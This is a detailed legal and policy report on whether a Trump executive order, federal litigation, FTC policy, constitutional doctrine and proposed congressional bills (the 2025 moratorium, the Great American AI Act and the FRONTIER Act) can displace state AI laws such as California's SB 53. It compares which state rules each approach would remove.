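Under the Constitution, state law is subordinate to the Constitution itself, the statutes Congress passes under it and the country's treaties. An executive order does not have that status because it is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him. It can direct federal lawyers to sue California, but it cannot release a developer from SB 53. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only where Congress has given them power over the subject.

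The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused because its rules barred another challenge, and the Court sided with Texas. A president who could not override a state's procedural rule to comply with an international judgment probably could not override a state safety law to pursue a policy.

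Trump's order stays within this limit. Agencies must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and it leaves displacing state law to a bill that White House advisers were to draft. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

### Grants with conditions

States have no right to most federal grants, so attaching conditions to that money is a more promising way to influence their AI laws. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. Such a condition must be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the grant, and the sum cannot be so large that the state has no real choice. The president has less freedom than Congress to set conditions, because a department can generally add only those allowed by the statute that authorizes the grant.

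The order is aimed mainly at the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. States with "onerous" AI laws were to lose BEAD money left over after network construction, as far as federal law allows. Departments also had to consider attaching AI conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state could keep such a law and still receive one of these grants if it signed a binding promise not to enforce the law during the grant period. If a California agency needed the money, for example, the state might have to forgo penalties under SB 53 for a year or more.

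A state could argue in court that its AI law has nothing to do with broadband. To counter that argument, the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks and the applications that depend on them. The connection is weak for the frontier laws, since a duty to publish a safety framework does not slow cable installation.

The broadband condition also depends on a list of onerous laws, which the Commerce Department had to publish by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The list was still missing in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay also postponed a deadline for the Federal Communications Commission. Trump had told its head to start considering, within 90 days of the list's publication, a national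 disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

### The task force and xAI's lawsuits

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Its founding memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gave it the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The memo lists three grounds for a challenge: the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is otherwise unlawful.

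In the two best-known cases since then, the department supported xAI, the private company that makes the chatbot Grok, instead of starting its own suit. xAI has sued three states.

| Law | xAI sued | Main arguments | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013, on disclosing training data | December 2025 | Compelled speech; loss of trade secrets | Judge refused to block the law; xAI appealed |
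| Colorado SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination | 9 April 2026 | Free speech; interstate commerce; vagueness; equal protection | Case paused on 27 April without a ruling |
| Minnesota HF 1606, on software that makes fake nude images | 27 July 2026 | Free speech | Judge refused to block the law on 4 September; xAI appealed |

The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt under Trump's order to invalidate a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's 2024 act denied people equal protection. The act required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past injustice. According to Jenner & Block, the department's complaint did not raise the act's effect on interstate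 commerce, although Trump's order lists that ground first. This equal-protection argument would not help against SB 53, which has no rules on race or sex.

Colorado rewrote its act before any judge considered these arguments. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) halted enforcement on 27 April at the parties' request. The state's attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block while a case continues. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

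The standstill also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including the narrower act due to apply from January 2027. If Colorado adopted its rules on 1 March 2027, xAI filed on 29 March and the judge ruled against xAI on 1 July, the attorney general could still act only on violations after 15 July, more than six months after the new act began to apply. The judge appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the rewrite may have made some or all of the claims moot, because it removed many of the disputed provisions. The remaining notice and explanation requirements could still support a claim about compelled speech.

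In August, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's "nudify" ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, and also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The decision did not address whether the ban violates free speech, so it sets no precedent on that question.

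In November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the term Trump now wants agencies to use for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the new body will absorb the earlier task force and also direct prosecutions of people who use AI for crimes such as fraud. It will therefore have to divide its time between challenges to state laws and criminal cases, and the department has not disclosed how many staff it will have.

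### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

An existing federal statute can preempt a state AI law without a new act of Congress. In August 2025, for example, a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms remove deceptive election deepfakes, because a 1996 statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has looked for a similar conflict between state AI laws and section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices.

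Trump's order gave the commission until 11 March 2026 to explain when section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". It published a proposed policy statement on 1 July. The argument, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets it out, has three steps:

- A company deceives its customers if it deliberately designs an AI system to pursue an undisclosed aim ahead of the user's own. Ordinary errors that result from the limits of the technology do not count.
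- A state law that requires the distortion does not excuse it.
- The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but a state law that requires conduct forbidden by section 5 conflicts with it and therefore gives way.

Suppose a recruiter asks software to rank applicants by their likely sales. If the vendor secretly adjusts the ranking so that men and women do equally well, the recruiter doesn't get the ranking they asked for. The FTC's announcement (2026) cited Colorado's AI act as its example of a law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs. By then, Colorado had repealed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so the example was much weaker.

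The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) replied that obeying a law that protects consumers does not deceive them, and that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) argued in a joint comment that the statement itself violates free speech, because it would let federal officials judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that some supporters of preemption also questioned whether the proposal would work.

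The commission objects to *undisclosed* distortions, so the vendor could avoid deceiving the recruiter by explaining that state law required the adjustment. Unless the state forbids that explanation, the vendor can obey both laws, and a court has no direct conflict to resolve.

The statement was still a proposal when public comments closed on 31 July. Adopting it would not by itself preempt any state law, because a policy statement lacks the force of a regulation and judges interpret the FTC Act for themselves. The statement could still influence judges, or put companies on notice of how the commission intends to enforce section 5. The theory fits SB 53 poorly, because the law does not require developers to change what a model produces. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk serves the same purpose as section 5.

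### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily?

The Commerce Clause bars states from favouring their own businesses or burdening interstate trade too heavily. Under a test from 1970, a burden is too heavy if it is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, uses this limit to argue for a division of labour in which states could punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and Congress would govern how companies develop models for a national market. It argues that state rules on development impose costs far outside the state, that start-ups can least afford those costs, and that courts should weigh them against the benefits to the state's residents. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that xAI made a related argument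 against Colorado, objecting that the state's 2024 act applied to any system that affected even one resident.

The Supreme Court made such arguments harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state.

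The producers also lost on the weighing of burdens against benefits, but only five to four, and the majority did not agree on why. Three of its members thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden. Justice Barrett, the remaining member of the majority, disagreed, as did the four dissenters. Five justices were thus willing to treat high nationwide compliance costs as a substantial burden, which leaves some room for a16z's argument.

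SB 53 would probably survive this test. It applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and many of the largest are Californian, so the cost does not fall mainly on outsiders with no say in the state's politics. The law does not dictate how to build a model, and its paperwork and reporting duties are a small expense for a large frontier developer. Californians are among the possible victims of a catastrophe, so the benefit is at least partly local, although a court might ask how much a published framework reduces the danger.

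The patchwork argument is also weaker for the frontier laws than for some older rules. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck crossing both states could not lawfully use the same pair. By contrast, a frontier developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadlines in California, New York and Illinois.

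A challenger would have a better case against a stricter law. California's November 2026 proposals include baseline safety standards and would let the state order a model shut down. Since developers usually offer one model nationwide, those rules could determine what people in Texas can use. The pork ruling suggests that this effect would not automatically invalidate the rules, but the burden would be much larger and California would need better evidence of the benefit.

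### Do compelled safety disclosures violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as censorship. Lawfare distinguishes three standards that courts apply to disclosure laws. The most lenient covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product, such as a list of ingredients, and the state usually wins. An intermediate standard applies to other commercial speech. For noncommercial speech, the state normally has to show a compelling reason for the law and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim, a test that few laws pass.

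California has lost several such cases before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024), the court left in place an order blocking a requirement that companies assess and report whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. It reasoned that the reports forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject, even though they went to the state and not to the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), the court ruled against a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California settled in 2025 and gave up those requirements.

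A dispute over climate reports may be more informative for AI because it also concerns risk. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked California's SB 261 pending an appeal. The law would have required thousands of large companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks by 1 January 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). The court did not block SB 253, a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. At the hearing on 9 January, the judges explored the difference between standardised facts and a narrative that depends on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*.

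California has done better so far with AB 2013, its law on training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block it. Reason (2026) quotes his finding that the disclosures are commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model. But according to Lawfare, he reviewed the law more closely than courts traditionally review disclosure rules and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The state's attorney general defended the law before the Ninth Circuit in July as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). CAIDP expected a decision later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

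Under these cases, some parts of SB 53 are much safer from a First Amendment challenge than others. The safer parts include the requirements to disclose a model's release date, how much outside evaluators tested it and what happened in a critical safety incident, because these are facts about a company's product and conduct. The ban on materially misleading statements is also fairly secure where it covers what a company tells customers, because the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising. The whistleblower rules mostly restrict retaliation and would not depend on the outcome of such a challenge.

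The framework and the summaries of risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In them, a large developer must explain at what point a model could contribute to mass deaths and whether its safeguards are adequate. Experts disagree about both, so a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to take a public position in a controversy, as with the reports on children's safety or climate risk.

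California has good answers to a First Amendment challenge. SB 53 concerns physical dangers from the developer's own product, while the laws in *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* pressed companies to judge other people's speech. Developers also choose their own thresholds, so the state does not tell them what opinion to express. Preventing a catastrophe would count as a compelling aim under any standard, though the state would still have to explain why confidential filings would not be enough. The Ninth Circuit could plausibly uphold the framework rules or strike them down. Its decision would not bind federal judges in New York and Illinois, which are in other circuits.

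California chose disclosure in SB 53 as a lighter alternative to the safety mandates in SB 1047, but disclosure is the kind of duty most open to a free-speech challenge. A rule requiring developers to secure their model weights would be harder to describe as compelled speech, because it would regulate conduct. Rules on what a model may produce would also be open to a free-speech challenge, since xAI already argues that Colorado was forcing it to alter Grok's expression.

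No developer appears to have sued over SB 53. If one sued now and requested an emergency order blocking the law, xAI's experience in Minnesota suggests that a judge would ask why the developer had waited eleven months.

### Has pressure changed state law anyway?

Colorado's AI act is the best candidate for a state law set aside without an act of Congress. Trump's order criticised the act by name, xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the legislature replaced it within weeks. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The timetable supports part of that account. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that a state working group proposed a much narrower law on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 1 May, and both chambers had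 passed it by 9 May.

The lawsuits therefore cannot explain why Colorado chose a narrower law, though they may have sped up its passage. The order came before the working group's proposal and could have influenced it. But Governor Polis had wanted changes to the act since 2024, and EPIC notes that he also supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, so he needed little persuading from the federal government. The clearest effect of the litigation is the halt to enforcement, which Colorado accepted without losing in court.

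Elsewhere, legislators mostly continued to regulate AI. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were regulating AI more six months after the order. Illinois then enacted its outside audit requirement, and California and New York passed stricter chatbot laws for minors. Some lawmakers may have quietly weakened or dropped bills for fear of a lawsuit or a lost grant, but this would be hard to detect from the laws that passed.

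## What would preemption by Congress remove, and what is the case for it?

Congress can displace state AI laws directly, which Trump's executive order could not do. How many it would displace depends on a few words in each proposal, and three proposals made since May 2025 differ widely. The first would have suspended nearly every state rule that singles out AI, while the third would displace only rules that require AI developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. None of the three sets a federal floor, a minimum standard that would leave stricter state rules in force.

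### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It would have exempted laws that made it easier to use AI, as well as generally applicable laws, such as a ban on fraud that applies whether or not the fraudster uses AI. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced the states' AI-specific laws with "essentially nothing".

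The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, explains that a moratorium, unlike permanent preemption, pauses a state's legal authority for a limited time without nullifying its laws. The suspended laws would have taken effect again in 2035. But ten years was almost four times as long as ChatGPT had existed when the Senate voted, so many of them would have been obsolete by then.

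Supporters shortened the moratorium to five years to try to reach a compromise, but failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption in general, because even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed. The Trump administration tried again later that year, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that two pieces of 2025 legislation ended up without preemption.

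### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would create federal duties for frontier developers and, for three years, stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Its savings clause would preserve generally applicable laws, the enforcement powers the draft gives to states, and laws on "post-deployment activities", such as how companies offer or use an AI product.

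The draft therefore depends on a distinction between developing a model and using it. Under the draft, development includes choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists where development ends and use begins as one of the draft's open questions.

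Courts would have to interpret "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. Some statutes preempt any state law "relating to" a subject, which covers even laws loosely connected to it. The federal law on spam email uses "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject. Bullock expects courts to read the draft's phrase as narrower than the first and broader than the second, and to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses.

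Suppose a state bans companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, the law seems to regulate deployment. But if only retraining the model works reliably, a court might decide that the law regulates development. For this reason, Bullock thinks child-safety chatbot laws such as Idaho's could count as either.

He is more certain that the draft would remove California's AB 2013 on training data, parts of Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's 2026 act on automated decisions. HB 149, for example, forbids developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, which plainly concerns development. His view on Colorado is harder to accept, because most of that act's duties fall on the employers and lenders that use the software, and developers only have to supply documents.

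Trahan's office agreed about AB 2013 and added the part of SB 942 that requires hidden markers in AI-generated content. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" instead of preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't make this distinction. Either way, the three states could no longer enforce their own statutes, though their attorneys general could help enforce the federal one.

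Bullock worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. California's proposals of November 2026, for example, include baseline safety standards and independent testing during training. These are rules on development, so the draft would prevent the state from adopting them until the three years were over.

### The FRONTIER Act

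On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which drops the distinction between development and deployment. Section 9 would instead bar states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, audits and verification by third parties, and incident reporting. The bar has no expiry date.

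Four savings clauses preserve state laws that:

- apply generally and do not target AI developers
- regulate how deployers and users employ AI, provided that they put no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release
- protect minors from harm by AI systems
- govern how "State governments" buy or use AI.

This wording would remove far less than the June draft. Training-data summaries, chatbot rules and notices about automated decisions mostly fall outside the three subjects. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill.

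The word "new" makes it unclear which state obligations the clause would preempt, and deleting it would settle the matter. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its obligations are not new, or that a state duty identical to a federal one adds nothing new. A developer would reply that Congress wrote "adopt or enforce", and that a ban on enforcement would have little purpose if it spared every existing law. The sponsors' stated aim supports the developer, but judges differ on how much weight such statements deserve.

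It is also unclear whether the bar extends to smaller models. Section 9 refers throughout to "an AI model", while the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. If a state required the maker of a small biology model to publish the model's results on tests of weapons knowledge, the state could rely on the definition, and the company on the broader wording of section 9. If the company won, nobody could impose the duty, since the federal rules begin at 10^26 operations. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise that threshold but not lower it.

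The clause on incident reporting is broader still, covering reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the incident is catastrophic. Waymo builds the AI that drives its cars, which makes it a developer under section 9, so the clause, read literally, could cover its collision reports to California. A court would probably reject that reading, because the heading refers to frontier AI and California has required the reports since 2014. The drafters could avoid the dispute by writing "frontier model" instead of "AI model".

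Section 9 would still allow some of the most demanding rules. A state could apparently require a developer to secure model weights or maintain a shutdown procedure, because neither duty is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. It could not make the developer publish a description of the procedure or have an outsider check it. Section 9 would therefore bar the independent testing in California's November proposals, but the mandatory shutdown procedures might survive. If the state itself ordered a shutdown, the developer could argue that the order conflicted with the Commerce Secretary's power under the bill to suspend a dangerous model.

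The timing also leaves a gap, because Section 9 has no delayed start but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty that day, and the federal duty might not begin until 1 March 2028.

### A federal floor

None of these proposals would set a floor, meaning a federal minimum that lets states keep or add stricter rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in June that the Great American AI Act takes the floor of state legislation and "turns it into a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported.

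The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states go further. The act does this for factories, but it generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars. California may ask for a waiver, and other states may then copy its rules, so carmakers face at most two standards. This arrangement might suit frontier models, which developers also sell nationwide. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also cited the Clean Air Act, but as a precedent for a different kind of preemption, in which state attorneys general enforce a single federal standard.

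Under a federal floor, a judge may have to decide whether the state or federal rule is more protective. If the federal law set a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and omitted whistleblower protections, as the FRONTIER Act does, the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would be weaker and its whistleblower rules stronger. A judge who compared the laws provision by provision would strike the deadline and keep the rest. One who compared them as wholes might keep or strike all of SB 53. Congress could write the law to require a provision-by-provision comparison.

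The main drawback of a federal floor for companies is that they would still face different rules in different states. The floor would set a minimum in states that have no frontier law, but Illinois could still demand more than California.

### Eleven rules under the three proposals and a floor

In the table, "removed" means that the state or city could not enforce the rule while the provision was in force. The moratorium column shows the effect the moratorium would have had if it had passed and also covered later laws. The last column shows what would happen if Congress enacted the duties in the FRONTIER Act as a floor.

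| Rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: frameworks and transparency reports | Removed: regulates AI models | Removed: concerns development | Removed, unless "new" spares existing laws | Disputed: depends which rule is stricter |
| California SB 53: incident reports | Removed: regulates AI models | Disputed: many incidents follow release | Removed, unless "new" spares existing laws | 15-day deadline removed |
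| Illinois SB 315: yearly audits | Removed: regulates AI developers' models | Removed: checks development practices | Removed: audits are a named subject | Disputed: federal audits may be stricter |
| California SB 53: whistleblower protection | Disputed: regulates employers, not models | Disputed: concerns employment, but sponsors wanted a federal standard | Mostly kept: covers only disclosures by developers | Kept: no federal equivalent |
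| California AB 2013: training-data summaries | Removed: regulates AI systems | Removed: sponsors confirmed it | Kept: not about catastrophic risk | Kept |
| California SB 243: companion chatbots | Removed: regulates AI systems | Disputed: compliance may require retraining | Kept: outside the three subjects | Kept |
| Colorado SB 26-189: automated decisions | Removed: names decision software | Disputed: binds mainly users, partly developers | Kept: outside the three subjects | Kept |
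| Connecticut Public Act 23-16: AI inventory and assessments | Disputed: the state is governing itself | Kept: concerns agencies' use | Kept: express savings clause | Kept |
| Contract terms that cities take from the GovAI Coalition | Disputed: the city is acting as a buyer | Kept: concerns use | Disputed: savings clause names only state governments | Kept |
| California collision reports for self-driving cars | Disputed: the rules both permit and restrict the cars | Disputed: road testing may count as evaluation before release | Disputed, probably kept: wording covers any "AI model" | Kept |
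| New York City Local Law 144: audits of hiring software | Removed: names decision software | Kept: binds employers that use it | Kept: not about catastrophic risk | Kept |

The whistleblower row needs a qualification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives employees no way to report a violation. California's ban on retaliation would probably fill part of that gap. But section 9 covers a developer's disclosures to any "person" about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company might contest SB 53's requirement that it give monthly updates to an employee who used its anonymous channel.

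The row on city contracts depends on how the savings clause for procurement is worded. The GovAI terms require a vendor to notify the city of incidents, which resembles the incident reporting that section 9 reserves for federal law. The savings clause mentions only state governments, although section 9 also binds cities. A city could still invoke the market participant doctrine in court, but adding "and local" to the clause would be simpler.

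Local governments would gain nothing if Congress displaced the state frontier laws. SB 53 and SB 315 already restrict local rules on frontier AI, and if section 9 displaced those statutes, it would also stop San Francisco and Chicago from legislating on the same subjects. Both states accept in their own laws that a larger government may displace a smaller one's AI rules, so their better objection to federal preemption is that Congress might remove more protection than it supplies.

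### If a court struck the federal duties

The FRONTIER Act does not make its preemption of state law conditional on the federal duties surviving in court. A developer could challenge the federal framework requirement as compelled speech, on the same grounds that threaten SB 53. If the developer won, a court would have to decide whether the preemption in section 9 still applied. If it did, states could be barred from requiring disclosures that federal law no longer required.

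This is a question of severability, meaning whether part of a statute can survive without the rest. The bill has no severability clause. When the Supreme Court strikes down part of a statute, it normally keeps the rest unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted the rest alone. States would have a good argument that Congress meant the preemption as one half of a bargain. The sponsors' summary supports that argument by describing the preemption as matched to the functions that the act takes over.

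The states could also cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which concerned a federal law against sports betting. The Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate private parties but may not order states to refrain from legislating. Section 9 is phrased as such an order, but a court can read it as giving developers a right to follow one set of rules. That reading is harder to sustain if no federal duties accompany the section.

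An ordinary severability clause would make matters worse, because it would direct courts to leave in force whatever they had not struck down. The sponsors would instead need a sentence providing that section 9 stops applying to a subject whenever a court blocks the federal duty on that subject.

How much the states would lose depends on the ruling. If a court held that the federal framework duty violated free speech, SB 53's almost identical duty would probably be struck down for the same reason. The states would then mainly lose the chance to try another method, such as confidential filings or audits.

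Federal duties could also fail without any lawsuit. Under the bill, the largest developers would not have to hire a licensed verification organisation until a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first one. If the department never issued a licence, that duty would never begin, and states still could not require verifiers of their own.

### The case for one national rule

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which Obernolte and Trahan argue that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A model built in California can help someone in Ohio attack a power station in Texas, and neither Ohio nor Texas has a frontier law. On this view, a person's protection should not depend on where they live. This is a strong argument for a federal rule, but it supports a floor, which states could exceed, as well as it supports a ceiling.

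The argument from democracy supports a federal ceiling more clearly. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's people. Since developers generally offer one model nationwide, legislators in those states can shape what everyone uses, including the four-fifths who had no say in electing them. This argument has limited force against a duty to publish a document, which burdens people in other states little and may inform them. It would have much more force against a California order to shut down a model that Florida hospitals relied on.

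Another argument for preemption is the cost of complying with several states' rules. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that supporters think a federal standard would reduce fragmentation for companies that operate across state lines. By 2028 a large frontier developer will owe summaries of its internal risk assessments to offices in three states, registration filings to two, and incident reports to four recipients. These submissions will repeat much of the same information in different forms.

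There appears to be no sound estimate of what that duplication costs. The best-known figure for a patchwork comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated that fifty different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. That figure does not apply to frontier AI, because the foundation assumed that every state would legislate. Privacy laws also reach ordinary shops and clinics, whereas the frontier laws put most of their duties on a few very large companies. Even if a developer hired ten more compliance staff at $300,000 each, the $3 million a year would be 0.6% of the annual revenue at which it counts as large.

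A more serious problem would arise if one state required what another forbade. The three states' frontier laws contain no clear example of this, because a company that meets the shortest reporting deadline and writes the most detailed framework complies with all three on those points.

State chatbot laws are much harder to reconcile with one another. From January 2027, New York will forbid a chatbot to use what a minor said about their mental health in an earlier session. California's new law requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and a system that remembers earlier sessions would detect more threats. A company can obey both laws by treating users differently in each state, but it must then know where each user is and maintain two designs. Start-ups bear these costs too, because chatbot laws generally have no revenue threshold.

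The FRONTIER Act would leave the conflicting state chatbot rules in place, since it exempts laws that protect minors from preemption. It would make the rules uniform where the states already largely agree. The moratorium would have removed the conflicting chatbot rules without replacing them with a federal protection for children. Someone who wants uniform rules mainly to reduce compliance costs therefore has more reason to support a federal chatbot law than section 9.

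### The replies

Defenders of state law point out that the states have converged without help from Congress. AEI describes the California, New York and Illinois acts as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the Future of Privacy Forum finds that the June draft closely follows the same template. If later states copy it too, each new law will add little work, but they don't have to copy it. California wrote the template, and its November proposals would go well beyond it if enacted.

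They also defend state laws as experiments. After New York City required audits of hiring software, researchers found that a law can produce very few audits if it lets employers decide whether it covers them. Other legislatures can learn from that with little harm to the rest of the country. Starting in 2028, Illinois will test whether yearly audits of frontier developers are workable. Congress has already learned from the states' definitions, as both 2026 bills would require a developer to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

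These two replies conflict. The more closely states copy California's law, the smaller the burden on companies, but the less anyone learns from comparing the results. If three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, they share its gaps. A defender of state law can still say that states are free to depart from California's model when it fails, a freedom that a permanent federal ceiling would remove.

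The objection about delay is based on Congress's record. More than twenty years after California passed a data-breach notification law, Congress still has not passed a general one. New York, by contrast, rewrote its frontier act within months of passing it. Bullock fears that a federal ceiling would lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely, because federal laws have been much harder to pass than state ones. The June draft partly addresses this concern by limiting preemption to three years, after which states could regulate again unless Congress acted again. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption but dropped the time limit, so a mistake in the act could last much longer.

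Bullock calls it a "very reasonable compromise" for Congress to displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents if it enacts strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act, introduced after he wrote, comes close to that compromise. The exchange is still uneven because of the uncertain wording on smaller models, the gap of up to a year, and the lack of a link between preemption and the federal rules.

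### Do bill counts measure the burden?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures, which exceeded 1,000 in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026 and calls the resulting compliance landscape "increasingly fragmented".

A bill imposes no duty until it becomes law, and most bills fail. Many that pass concern deepfakes, school policies or the state's own use of AI and impose no duties on model developers. Bill counts also include the same proposal twice when a sponsor introduces it in both chambers. The count can even rise when the regulatory burden falls, as it did when Colorado's SB 26-189 added one to the 2026 total but abolished the yearly impact assessments that the state's earlier act would have required.

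A better measure of the burden would count the separate things one kind of company has to do. For a large frontier developer, California's SB 53 added substantial work. New York's act adds a registration, a fee and a faster deadline to that, and Illinois adds an audit and another registration. The three laws together therefore require much less than three times the work of one. For a chatbot company, each additional law adds relatively more work, because the state rules on age checks, reminders and memory overlap less.

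Bill counts do reflect one real burden on companies, which have to track proposals that might pass and may delay a product or hire lobbyists because of a bill that never becomes law. This uncertainty is hardest on small firms. Preemption would reduce it only if its boundaries were clear, and the disputed entries in the table suggest that lawyers would argue about those boundaries for years.

### Where the bills stand

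None of the three proposals is law. The Great American AI Act never went beyond a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Neither committee appears to have voted on it by early December.

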